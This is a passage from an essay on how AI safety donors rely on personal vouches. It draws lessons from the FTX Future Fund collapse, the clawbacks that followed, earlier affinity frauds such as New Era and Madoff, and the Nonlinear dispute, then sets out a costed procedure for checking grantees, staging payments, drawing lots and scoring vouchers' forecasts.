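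Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022, with Beckstead in charge and MacAskill as an adviser. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion.

Part of this money went through regrantors. The fund began with 21, whose budgets would typically be between $250,000 and a few million dollars, to spend within about six months, according to FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program*. It wanted people with good judgement and diverse networks who would think of grants it was likely to miss, and it preferred those who didn't already have easy access to money. Anyone could ask to join. By April it had more than 100 regrantors, some with budgets of only $100,000.

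A regrantor found the project, dealt with the grantee and recommended a grant. The fund then checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and whether the grant suited a charity, usually within three days. It paid regrantors partly according to whether it later funded the same projects itself. It didn't publish their names. Some readers defended this, arguing that applicants would otherwise flatter the regrantors and tailor proposals to them, but it also meant outsiders couldn't tell who was vouching for whom. Manifund, which later adopted the model, names its regrantors.

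By mid-2022, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It classed 76 of these, worth $20 million, as AI work, and regrantors had chosen 60 of the 76. TIME reported that the fund gave more than $160 million in total in under nine months. About $33 million of that went to organisations connected with MacAskill, including $17.9 million to Longview and $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

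Suppose one of the regrantors had promised the three researchers $50,000 in September 2022, knowing their work well and judging it correctly, and the researchers had then quit their jobs, rented a room and started. In November, FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. None of the checks on the researchers could have prevented this, because the problem was with the funder.

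They would also have had little chance of investigating Bankman-Fried themselves. Professional investors, who had far more to gain from looking closely, lost $1.7 billion on FTX, according to AP (2026). A new group could at least have asked for the whole grant in advance, though this would have exposed it to another risk.

### Paying the money back

When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, those managing its remaining assets can try to recover some of the payments it made beforehand, to share among its creditors. These can include gifts made in the previous two years if the company was already insolvent, even if the recipients did nothing wrong. Gift recipients are in a weaker position than a landlord, for example, who gave the company something in return for its money.

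Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, repaid the most of any grantee whose settlement has attracted much notice. Its British and American charities together paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, as much as they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*. The British charity paid $4,246,503 of this, according to the UK Charity Commission, as quoted in *habryka's quick takes*. Effective Ventures says that all of the money came either from FTX originally or from donors who knew about and supported this use, so some of the cost may have fallen on donors who had nothing to do with FTX.

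Groups that had already spent their grants were in more trouble. Lightcone Infrastructure had received about $4 million, according to Habryka, and had spent nearly all of it on the projects FTX wanted to support. It offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets and cash, but the estate declined. In October 2023 the estate sought a subpoena for information about at least $6.5 million that FTX had sent to the Center for AI Safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023).

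Some of these disputes have lasted for years. The FTX estate sued Manifold Markets, the company Manifund grew out of, for $508,000 in 2024 and added Manifund to the case in July 2025. The estate now wants at least $1,508,000 from the two, and the parties had reached no agreement by September 2026, according to Protos' *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*.

These sums matter a great deal to small charities but very little to FTX's customers, who lost about $8 billion. Effective Ventures' entire repayment was about 0.3% of that. Many classes of customers have since recovered the full November 2022 value of their claims, according to Exame's *Magnata fundador da FTX pede que Suprema Corte dos EUA revise sua* (2026), which excludes any later rise in the price of the coins they held.

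Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years in prison and must forfeit $11 billion. In June 2026 an appeals court rejected his argument that the jury should have heard that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone. The court reasoned that the fraud took place when he moved customers' funds to Alameda, even if he fully meant to pay them back, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). In September he petitioned the Supreme Court, which was expected to decide by the end of the year whether to hear the case, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). He has also asked President Trump for a pardon. Without a successful appeal or pardon, he becomes eligible for release in 2044, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*.

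### A fraud that spread through honest recommendations

Donors and charities had been through something similar before. In 1989 John Bennett set up the Foundation for New Era Philanthropy in Pennsylvania. He told charities, many of them evangelical Christian, that anonymous benefactors would double any money they deposited with the foundation for about six months. The benefactors didn't exist. New Era was a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier depositors with money from later ones.

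A scheme like this has to grow very quickly. Suppose charities deposit $1 million in the first six months. To give them back $2 million, the foundation needs $2 million in new deposits, then $4 million to repay those, and so on. After five years it needs about $1 billion every six months. Charities that leave their money in for another round can delay the collapse but can't prevent it.

Bennett found new depositors largely because earlier ones recommended him. A charity that had sent New Era $100,000 and got back $200,000 truthfully told other charities about it. Well-known philanthropists also took part, which reassured people who might otherwise have wondered who the benefactors were.

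A satisfied charity's recommendation was almost no evidence that a matching programme was real. A real programme would have paid on time, but so does a Ponzi scheme until shortly before it collapses. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore close to 1, and a hundred such recommendations are barely better than one. Effective altruists who pointed to the grants Bankman-Fried had paid were in a similar position, because the payments showed that he was generous but not whose money it was.

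The warning came from Albert Meyer, who taught accounting at a small Christian college in Michigan that had sent New Era money. His superiors didn't welcome his doubts. He got the foundation's tax return, which showed far less interest than its supposed deposits should have earned, and took his findings to the authorities and the press. New Era filed for bankruptcy in May 1995, and Bennett later received a 12-year prison sentence.

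Depositors who lost money overall had lost about $135 million in total. Many of the charities that had made money agreed to return their gains, partly through a joint effort by evangelical groups, and the charities that had lost money eventually recovered most of it. This was possible because much of the missing money was still in other charities' accounts, whereas FTX's grantees had mostly spent their grants on salaries.

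New Era is a standard example of affinity fraud, which spreads through a group whose members trust one another because of something they share, such as a religion or a profession. The US Securities and Exchange Commission warns that fraudsters often recruit respected members of the group to promote the scheme. These members may believe the scheme is legitimate and lose their own money.

FTX fits this description only partly. Most of its victims were customers who had never heard of effective altruism or didn't care about it. But the movement supplied Alameda's first capital, most of its first staff and some of the reputation that Bankman-Fried later used.

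### Why so many vouches failed together

Suppose ten research groups each depend on a different donor, and each donor independently has a 5% chance of collapsing in a given year. The chance that at least half of the groups lose their money in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten depend on the same donor, the chance that they all lose their money that year is 5%.

A single group faces a 5% risk whether or not it shares a donor with the others, so it has no particular reason to find a different one. The danger is to the field as a whole, because ten groups that fail together can't help one another the way nine surviving groups could help a tenth, perhaps by hiring its staff. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it for funding, which was possible only because this other large donor still had money.

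If several people vouch for a donor by repeating one person's opinion, their vouches are worth no more than that person's, and worth nothing if that person never checked. By 2022 a newcomer could have found dozens of people in effective altruism who thought well of Bankman-Fried, but few of them had seen his accounts, and many must have assumed that MacAskill or Beckstead would know if something was wrong.

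They might have reasoned differently if they had heard the doubts. But people who voice doubts about a powerful person take a personal risk, and most of the benefit goes to others. One early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's influence in the movement discouraged people from speaking out, especially if they hoped to work for its organisations. Someone who did speak out says that Bankman-Fried threatened them, saying that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him instead. Even in 2023, when he was facing criminal charges, some of TIME's sources asked for anonymity because they feared for their careers.

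This silence misleads others, because people tend to treat a lack of complaints as a good sign. If the only people who know about a problem have strong reasons not to mention it, a grantee learns very little from hearing no complaints.

### When somebody does publish: the Nonlinear dispute

One response is to make private complaints public. Ben Pace, who worked at Lightcone Infrastructure, tried this in September 2023 by publishing *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* on an online forum. Nonlinear was a small organisation that supported new AI safety projects. Two people who had worked for it alleged that its leaders had treated them badly, including over pay, and had discouraged them from talking about it. Pace investigated for months and found much of this credible. He disclosed that he had searched for negative information and hadn't tried to give a balanced picture, and that he had paid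 the two main sources $5,000 each.

Nonlinear denied the main allegations, and in December it published a detailed reply with more than 100 pages of messages and other material that it said contradicted them. Much of the later argument was about procedure. Nonlinear had asked Pace to wait a week so that it could gather evidence, but he published without waiting. His critics thought this was unfair to people whose reputations were at stake. His defenders pointed out that he had already heard Nonlinear's side in a long conversation, and that the sources feared retaliation.

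No neutral body has ruled on the allegations, and readers who went through both documents still disagree about them. Some of the facts were on record, such as what the organisation had paid for, but much depended on what people had said to one another in private and how they had understood it. Months of investigation and a long reply didn't settle the dispute, so a donor is unlikely to settle a similar one in an afternoon of phone calls.

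### What does a bad vouch cost the person who gave it?

In the sociologist James Coleman's example of the ship held in Amsterdam, the London banker who vouched for its owner knew that the Amsterdam bank would come to him for £200,000 if the owner didn't pay. Nobody who vouched for Bankman-Fried had agreed to cover losses like this. If the three researchers had lost their promised $50,000, they could not have claimed it from MacAskill or the regrantor.

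MacAskill faced harsh public criticism, and his name will probably always be linked with FTX. But these consequences depended on a collapse so large that newspapers investigated who had known what. Most bad vouches never get that kind of attention. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is unusual in setting a penalty beforehand. It shrinks the budgets of speculators whose grants its evaluators rate poorly.

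A heavier penalty could also do harm. If people had to repay a grant whenever someone they praised disappointed a donor, they would stop praising anyone whose work was at all risky. They would also have a stronger reason to hide bad news about people they had endorsed. It makes more sense to hold them responsible for what they knew and didn't say than for how things turned out. By that standard, nobody could blame MacAskill for failing to foresee the fraud, but he would have had to explain why he said "Very much so!" without mentioning the warnings.

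### Honest people lose trust too

When a trusted person turns out to be a fraud, people may become suspicious of others who did nothing wrong. The best evidence comes from investment advice. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous Ponzi scheme in New York until December 2008, and many of his victims had heard of him through friends, clubs and Jewish charities. In *Trust Busting* (2018), Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker used his victims' addresses to study how people in the same communities treated other investment advisers afterwards.

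People in the affected communities took money away from advisers who had nothing to do with Madoff and put more into banks. The researchers estimate that these withdrawals came to about $363 billion. Madoff's clients lost between $17 billion and $20 billion of the money they had put in, so the withdrawals were around 20 times as large. Advisers in affected areas were also more likely to close. The effect seems to have spread through social networks, much as Madoff's reputation had.

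The people who withdrew their money didn't lose it as the victims did, although many of them probably earned less on it in a bank. Madoff's fraud also came to light during a financial crisis, when people everywhere were nervous about investing, so the crisis may explain some of the withdrawals. Comparing communities that had many victims with communities that had few reduces much of this problem, but perhaps not all of it, because his victims were richer than most people.

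Advisers who also helped clients with financial planning, which takes regular personal contact, had fewer withdrawals than other advisers. This is understandable, because clients who have talked to their adviser many times have their own reasons to trust him and rely less on general reputation, which they have just seen can be a poor guide.

If AI safety donors react the same way, a scandal will do the most damage to honest people they don't know well. The donor with $50,000 might keep listening to her friend at the laboratory but stop reading applications from strangers, even though her friend's kind of knowledge is what failed in Bankman-Fried's case. There is no comparable study of donors after FTX. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) says effective altruism had grown steadily until 2022 and was badly damaged by the collapse. Zachary Robinson,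 who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says the movement is "on an up right now" and points to attendance at a recent conference.

### What changed after 2022

The clearest changes were legal and administrative. Effective Ventures tightened its checks on donors, expanded its legal staff and decided to break up, so that the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can would become separate organisations with their own boards. It said the events of 2022 had made the downsides of centralisation much more obvious. Separate organisations are less likely to all fail if one of them accepts money it later has to return.

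It is harder to say whether the movement's leaders now respond differently to warnings. Effective Ventures commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The firm reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, conducted dozens of interviews, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the criminal fraud, though few people had claimed that anyone did. It would be more useful to know what the leaders did with the warnings they received, but Effective Ventures hasn't published what Mintz learned about that. It says publishing this could expose people who spoke in confidence and weaken its legal position, and admits that knowledge of a crime isn't the only concern.

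These are reasonable grounds for secrecy, similar to Linch's reasons for not publishing what a fund knows about applicants. But the secrecy also prevents donors today from judging how the same people would handle the next warning. In 2023, MacAskill and Beckstead both cited this investigation as their reason for not answering questions.

Some information now reaches donors sooner. In September 2026, Manifund disclosed that it had hired Caroline Ellison, who was Alameda's chief executive when it collapsed, pleaded guilty to fraud, and left prison that January. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports considerable uproar over the decision, although her job is administrative. Protos accepts that there is nothing wrong with hiring someone who has reformed, but objects that Manifund is still fighting FTX's estate over money. Austin Chen defended the decision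 publicly. Donors can decide whether she deserves another chance and give elsewhere if they dislike the hire. In 2018, only a small circle had the information to make that sort of choice about Bankman-Fried.

The field still depends on very few donors. Coefficient Giving alone accounts for more than half of what the funders in Manifund's bulletin expected to give in 2026. Nobody has suggested that its money is unsound, and its main donors made their fortunes long ago. But if those donors changed their minds about AI safety, most of the groups they support would have to look for money at the same time from funders who together give less.

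The money that may arrive from Anthropic's staff in 2027 would depend on one company's share price, although coming from hundreds or thousands of people makes it look much safer. These donors will choose different grantees, and some will give more wisely than others, but nearly all of them hold the company's shares, and many can't sell until spring. If the price halves before then, they will all have half as much to give, including the friend who vouched for the three researchers.

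## How can a donor use personal trust more safely?

A donor can keep relying on people she trusts and lose less when they are wrong. She can ask them more specific questions, talk to somebody the grantee didn't choose, and pay out the grant in a way that reduces the cost of a mistake.

Nobody seems to have tested a full procedure of this kind on AI safety grants. The one below is based on research on hiring and science funding where possible. The rest, including nearly all of the time estimates, is judgement.

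| Step | $5,000 grant | $50,000 grant | $500,000 grant | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write down what the grant should achieve, and by when | 5 min | 30 min | 2 h | Judgement |
| Question the voucher | 25 min | 30 min | 1 h | Partly hiring research |
| Talk to other referees, including one the grantee didn't suggest | – | 1 h 30 min | 6 h | Partly hiring research |
| Trace where each opinion came from | – | 15 min | 1 h | Judgement |
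| Ask earlier funders whether they declined | 5 min | 1 h | 3 h | Judgement |
| Check registration, accounts and past work | 15 min | 2 h | 12 h | Mostly judgement |
| Put any doubts to the grantee | 5 min | 1 h | 6 h | Economic theory |
| Set the terms of the grant | 5 min | 1 h 15 min | 9 h | Economic theory |
| Total | 1 h | 8 h | 40 h | |

Larger grants justify more hours of checking because a mistake costs more. Suppose a group has a 35% chance of being good after a friend vouches for it, and eight hours of checks would screen out half of the bad groups and one in ten of the good ones. The checks would raise the share of funded groups that are good to 49%. If each grant is $50,000, the average amount granted per good group falls from $143,000 to about $102,000, which saves about $1,600 for each hour of checking. If each grant is $5,000, the saving is only about $160 an hour, and the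 checks also take up the time of the people the donor phones.

A donor who doesn't have the time can also wait. Lightcone Commons tells funders they can give less in a round if they don't reach a firm enough view soon enough.

### What to ask the voucher

The donor should first ask her friend what he saw firsthand, and when. The Government of Canada's *Tips for the Reference Checker* recommends asking referees for facts, incidents and examples of behaviour instead of opinions. It also recommends asking the same questions about every applicant and writing the answers down almost word for word. So the donor might ask her friend to describe an experiment of the founder's that failed, and what the founder did the next week. If he last worked with the founder five years ago, he is describing someone with five years' less experience than she has now.

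The best evidence for such questions comes from job interviews. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the average correlation with job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews, which follow a fixed set of questions, and 0.19 for unstructured ones. If we again assume bell curves, an interviewer choosing between two candidates would pick the better one 64% of the time with a structured interview and 56% with an unstructured one. The correlations vary a lot between workplaces. In about nine out of ten workplaces, the correlation should be at least 0.18 for structured interviews and at least about zero for unstructured ones.

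Those interviews were with the candidates themselves. *Reference Checking*, guidance from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), says that structure makes references more accurate too. But *Reference Checking: Moving from Good to Better* (2016) said that formal research had not yet distinguished careful, structured reference checks from casual chats with former employers. A donor who structures reference checks is therefore relying on evidence about interviews, though adding the structure takes little effort.

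In our judgement, the donor should also ask her friend for the strongest reason not to fund the group. A friend who would feel disloyal volunteering a fault may find it easier to answer a direct question. If he says the founder has never managed anyone, he has at least thought about her weaknesses. A friend who shared an office with the founder for two years and can't name any may be unwilling to say what they are. Every founder has some weakness, so the donor should decide before asking which ones would matter for this grant.

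Then she can ask him to compare the founder with people he can name. In *Rating accuracy, leniency, and rater perceptions when using the RPM and BARS* (Feeney, Daljeet and colleagues, 2024), 152 people watched videos of others doing a task and rated them either against each other or on a fixed scale. Comparing people did more to curb generous ratings, although the raters thought the fixed scale was fairer and more accurate. Names probably work better than percentiles, because a kind man can put everyone he likes in the top tenth but can't rank them all above the same colleague.

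The donor should also ask about ties, including whether the person vouching has lent the founder money, dated her or thought of joining the group. A fund may require someone with such ties to recuse himself. The donor has nobody to replace him, so she can use his firsthand observations but give less weight to his predictions.

### Whom else to ask

Applicants choose referees who will praise them. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes a study of recommendation letters for trainee therapists, in which the ratings were so uniformly high that they didn't help predict who would be good at the job.

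The easiest way to find a referee the founder didn't suggest is to ask her own referees who else knows her. A list of reference questions published by Workforce includes this one. The most useful new referee is often someone from a project that went badly, because the founder is unlikely to have offered that name.

OPM recommends at least three referees and says that a structured phone call takes about 20 minutes. Calling more than four referees probably adds little. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of research funding in which the average reviewer's score predicted a funding board's decisions better than any single reviewer's did. Averaging the scores of more than four reviewers brought no real gain. But the study only measured how well reviewers predicted the board's decisions, which may have been wrong.

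The donor can check whether the referees are repeating one another by asking each how they formed their view and who first told them about the project. If two name the same source, she should count their views as one on that point, though they may still be independent on another. For example, a supervisor who heard about the new research idea from the donor's friend can have a first-hand opinion of the founder's work.

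### Earlier funders and paperwork

The donor should first ask the founder about any other funding applications and their outcomes. This takes one email, and the funders can confirm the answer. Linch lists four possibilities that a new grantmaker can't easily tell apart: other funders never saw the project, or they rejected it for good reasons, for bad reasons, or for reasons that don't matter to this donor. So besides asking the funders whether they rejected the project, the donor should ask whether the reason was something she couldn't find out from the application, because adverse selection is most worrying in that case.

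Other funders can be slow to reply. Austin Chen of Manifund suggested telling them that a grant will go ahead in 48 hours unless they object. That suits a $50,000 grant, as long as the donor remembers that a funder who doesn't reply may just be away.

Checking registration means finding out which legal body will receive the money and whether it is on the official register of charities or companies. If a fiscal sponsor will hold the money, the donor should get confirmation directly from the sponsor. Similarly, when its evaluators recommend a group that hasn't applied, Lightcone Commons asks them for basic details, such as the kind of legal entity, and a basic check against fraud. A group more than a year or two old should also have accounts, and financial records can expose fraud, as a tax return did in the New Era case.

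A new group has no accounts to check, so most of the two hours should go to its members' past work. Sackett and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.33 between job performance and work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the job. Reading an old paper is a rough equivalent, and a donor who can't judge the paper can pay someone to spend an hour assessing it.

### Making a mistake cheaper

Even after all this, the donor will often be wrong, so the terms of the grant matter. Carnehl and colleagues describe an economic model in which a funder gives every newcomer one grant and renews it only for those who did the work. Each researcher knows her own chance, λ, of having another idea worth funding in any given period. She works instead of coasting if

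*λ ≥ r × κ ÷ (v − κ)*

where v is what a grant is worth to her, κ is what the effort costs her, and r is how heavily she discounts the future. If v is 10, κ is 6 and r is 10%, she works if her chance of another good idea is at least 15%. The promise of renewal therefore motivates people who expect to come back, but not someone who only wants one grant. The model also assumes that the funder can see afterwards who worked, which in research can be hard.

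A donor can get some of the same benefit by paying a single grant in stages. Suppose she pays $15,000 of a $50,000 grant immediately and the other $35,000 only if the group passes a check that 90% of good groups and 40% of bad ones would pass. If 35% of groups are good, the average amount lost on bad groups falls from $32,500 per grant to about $18,900. Her total spending for each good group she fully funds falls from about $143,000 to $112,000, although one good group in ten loses its second payment.

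She can reduce that harm by making the second payment depend on serious work instead of success. In another model that Carnehl and colleagues discuss, a funder who wants people to try risky projects has to tolerate early failure, because otherwise people will choose safe ones. A written account of an idea that didn't work should be enough to release the money, but she shouldn't pay a grantee who reports nothing.

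Paying a grant in stages also shifts some risk to the grantee, who may have quit a job because of the promised money. When FTX collapsed, some grantees never received money they had been promised. To reduce that risk, the donor can deposit the whole sum with a fiscal sponsor at the start, with instructions about when to release it.

A donor can cap the share of her giving that depends on any one voucher. Half of her giving over three years seems a reasonable limit, counting grants recommended by people who mostly repeat him, though that figure is a judgement. If he is her best source, the cap may make her average grant slightly worse. But it limits the damage if he has an unnoticed weakness, such as favouring confident founders, and it forces her to find other people to compare him with.

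Wang's study gives some support for this. It tests the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund something the rest of the panel would reject. Wang took 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected and asked which were most worth rescuing. When the number of rescued papers was a tenth of the number accepted, those with the best average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. Choosing papers by one reviewer's enthusiasm did about as well as choosing at random.

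Those reviewers scored papers, and most had presumably never worked with the authors, whereas the donor's friend shared an office with the founder. The result is therefore a stronger reason to worry about the S-process, in which one keen evaluator can fund a project the others think is worthless, than about a friend with first-hand knowledge. Citations are also a poor guide to whether work makes AI safer.

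### Money for people nobody knows

The steps so far improve the donor's choice among people her network can reach. To fund anyone else, she has to set money aside, perhaps a tenth of what she gives each year. She can give it to a programme with open applications. Or she can spend about two hours reading short proposals on a public site such as Manifund, discard any that look weak or harmful, and fund one of the rest at random.

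Several science funders draw lots to choose between proposals. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that most set a quality threshold and choose at random among the proposals above it. It also notes that a clearly stronger proposal can lose to a weaker one this way. The donor can avoid this by funding an obvious winner directly and drawing lots only between proposals she can't rank.

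The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, began testing jury selection and a lottery side by side in 2017. In each round of a programme for risky ideas, a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals, and the foundation then drew the same number by lot from all those the jury considered eligible. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications. This suggests that the jury's final ranking added little, although publication is a low bar and experts had already screened every proposal in the draw.

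The British Academy has used a partial lottery for its small research grants since 2022. Applications rose by about 70%, and around 60% of them passed the quality threshold, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders.

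The draw itself probably caused little of this change. Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky dip for research funding* reports that an analysis of earlier rounds had found random selection would have made no difference to awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or region. Instead, the pool of applicants changed. The academy's chief executive says in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that people who had previously ruled themselves out now applied. A donor who draws lots privately won't attract new applicants this way, because strangers won't hear about the draw.

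A German teaching foundation held a lottery before peer review (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025, *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*). Applicants sent an outline of at most 1,500 characters, and only the 500 drawn by lot had to write a full proposal. Women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’*. The study compares the scheme before and after the change, so something else may have contributed. The most useful result for a donor is that hundreds of people avoided writing a long application that was likely to fail.

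None of these trials shows that lotteries choose better projects than experts do. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because it doesn't yet know what the research achieved.

### Keeping a voucher's record

A donor who asks her friend for the probability that each grant will succeed can later check how good his forecasts were. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

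Suppose he gives three grants chances of success of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the second one fails. His score is

*(0.1² + 0.8² + 0.3²) ÷ 3 = 0.247*

Someone who always said 0.5 would score 0.25, so he has barely beaten a person who knows nothing.

But three grants are too few to judge him by. Even if his probabilities were exactly right, he would score 0.247 or worse 28% of the time. He would also score better than 0.247 a quarter of the time by luck if each grant had only a 50% chance of success. With 30 grants, the donor could fairly easily tell someone whose picks succeed 80% of the time from someone whose picks succeed 50% of the time, but at three grants a year she would need ten years to collect that many. She can speed this up by asking him for probabilities on other people's grants too.

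She should also ask him about groups he doesn't recommend. If the strict friend in the earlier example honestly gave each group he endorsed a 50% chance, he would score 0.25 on them and look useless, even though his vouch was worth a lot. His skill is visible only if the record also includes the groups he wouldn't endorse, of which about 11% were good. Across all 100 groups he would score 0.13, compared with 0.16 for somebody who said 20% every time.

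The outcome needs a definition, a deadline and a judge before the money goes out. Otherwise, when the second grant yields a paper that nobody uses, he can say he only meant a paper, and his score improves from 0.247 to 0.047.

### Being fair to the person discussed

The donor should tell the founder before contacting people she didn't suggest, and let her rule some of them out, such as an employer who doesn't know she is leaving. The Government of Canada's *Reference Checks* requires a job candidate's consent before anyone contacts referees outside the public service. Donors have no such rule to follow, but they can easily extend the same courtesy.

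If a doubt could determine the donor's decision, the founder should hear it and have a chance to answer. This may benefit the donor too. In a theoretical model by Carnehl and colleagues, the best procedure shows applicants their preliminary review and lets them appeal for a full check, and the funder gains nothing by hiding the review. However, the model leaves out frightened sources. A former employee may speak only if the founder never learns of it, and even a vague question to the founder could identify them.

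The donor should then ask the source what she may repeat. If the answer is nothing, she can look for the same fact elsewhere. If she can't find it, she may still decline to give, since nobody is entitled to her money, but she shouldn't pass the story on to other donors as though she had confirmed it. Her notes should separate what people saw from what they heard, and she should delete them when she no longer needs them. When she says no, she should give the real reason if she can. With only one applicant, she should have time to do this, though a large fund may not.

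### What the checks cost other people

Some grants can't wait for a week of phone calls, as with the two researchers Catherine Brewer described. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman observes that a project often needs a commitment quickly but can wait for the money. So the donor can promise the grant on the first day, provided her checks find no serious problems by a set date. Lightcone Commons offers something similar through its early grants, which a later round can reimburse. The funder chooses whether to review each early grant herself, have staff use a checklist, or let the money go out at once.

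Stein-Perlman also warns against encouraging people to hold back an opportunity until it is urgent. A donor who skips her checks whenever a request is urgent gives people a reason to make their requests urgent.

If ten donors each ask a three-person group for a budget, a call and three referees, the group loses weeks and its referees answer the same questions ten times. For a $5,000 donation, the donor should accept whatever application the group has already written. For a larger donation, she can ask the referees if she may share her notes with another donor, though the two donors' opinions will then no longer be independent.

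The hardest problem with calling people about a founder is that the calls can start rumours. Everyone the donor calls learns that she has questions about the founder, and a question like "Have you heard anything worrying?" invites gossip. Asking only about what people saw themselves reduces the risk, but they may still wonder why she called.

The checks could also make the donor too cautious. If she asks four people for the strongest reason not to fund a group, she will get four reasons, and an unusual project will attract more objections than a conventional one. When the worst a research project can do is waste money, she should set most objections aside and rely on the small first payment. She should be stricter when a bad grantee could do harm.

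### The $50,000 case

Suppose our donor does all this for the three researchers. She starts at 35%, the more cautious estimate that the research on endorsements suggested. She writes down that the grant will count as a success if a group that none of the three works for publicly uses their method by the end of 2028.

Her friend says he shared an office with the founder for two years and watched her finish two projects and drop a third. He thinks the strongest reason against funding her is that she has never managed anyone. He ranks her above two colleagues he names and below another. He admits he has thought about joining the group. He gives it a 70% chance.

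The founder's former supervisor also praises her, but heard about the new project from the friend. The donor treats this praise as half a repeat of the friend's opinion and raises her estimate to 43%. The supervisor suggests calling a man who worked on the dropped project. He complains that the founder left him with a half-finished dataset, and lets the donor raise this with her without naming him. The founder replies that her contract had ended, and sends the notes she wrote for whoever took over. Both accounts seem true, and the donor leaves her estimate at 43%.

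The founder has applied to one fund, which replies within two days that it hasn't looked at the application yet. The group has no legal status or accounts, but a fiscal sponsor confirms that it will take the money. The donor reads the founder's last paper and understands about half of it.

The checks have taken eight hours over nine days, and the project is still more likely to fail than to succeed. She funds it anyway, because failure would probably only waste money and she knows of nothing better. She sends the sponsor $45,000. The researchers get $20,000 of it now and $25,000 in four months, once they have sent her an honest account of what they tried. She gives the other $5,000 to a stranger. If she gives $50,000 a year, the cap allows her to give another $30,000 on this friend's word over the next two years.

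She records his forecast, 0.7, next to her own, 0.43. If nobody has used the method by the end of 2028, he scores 0.49 on this grant and she scores 0.18. If somebody has, he scores 0.09 and she scores 0.32.
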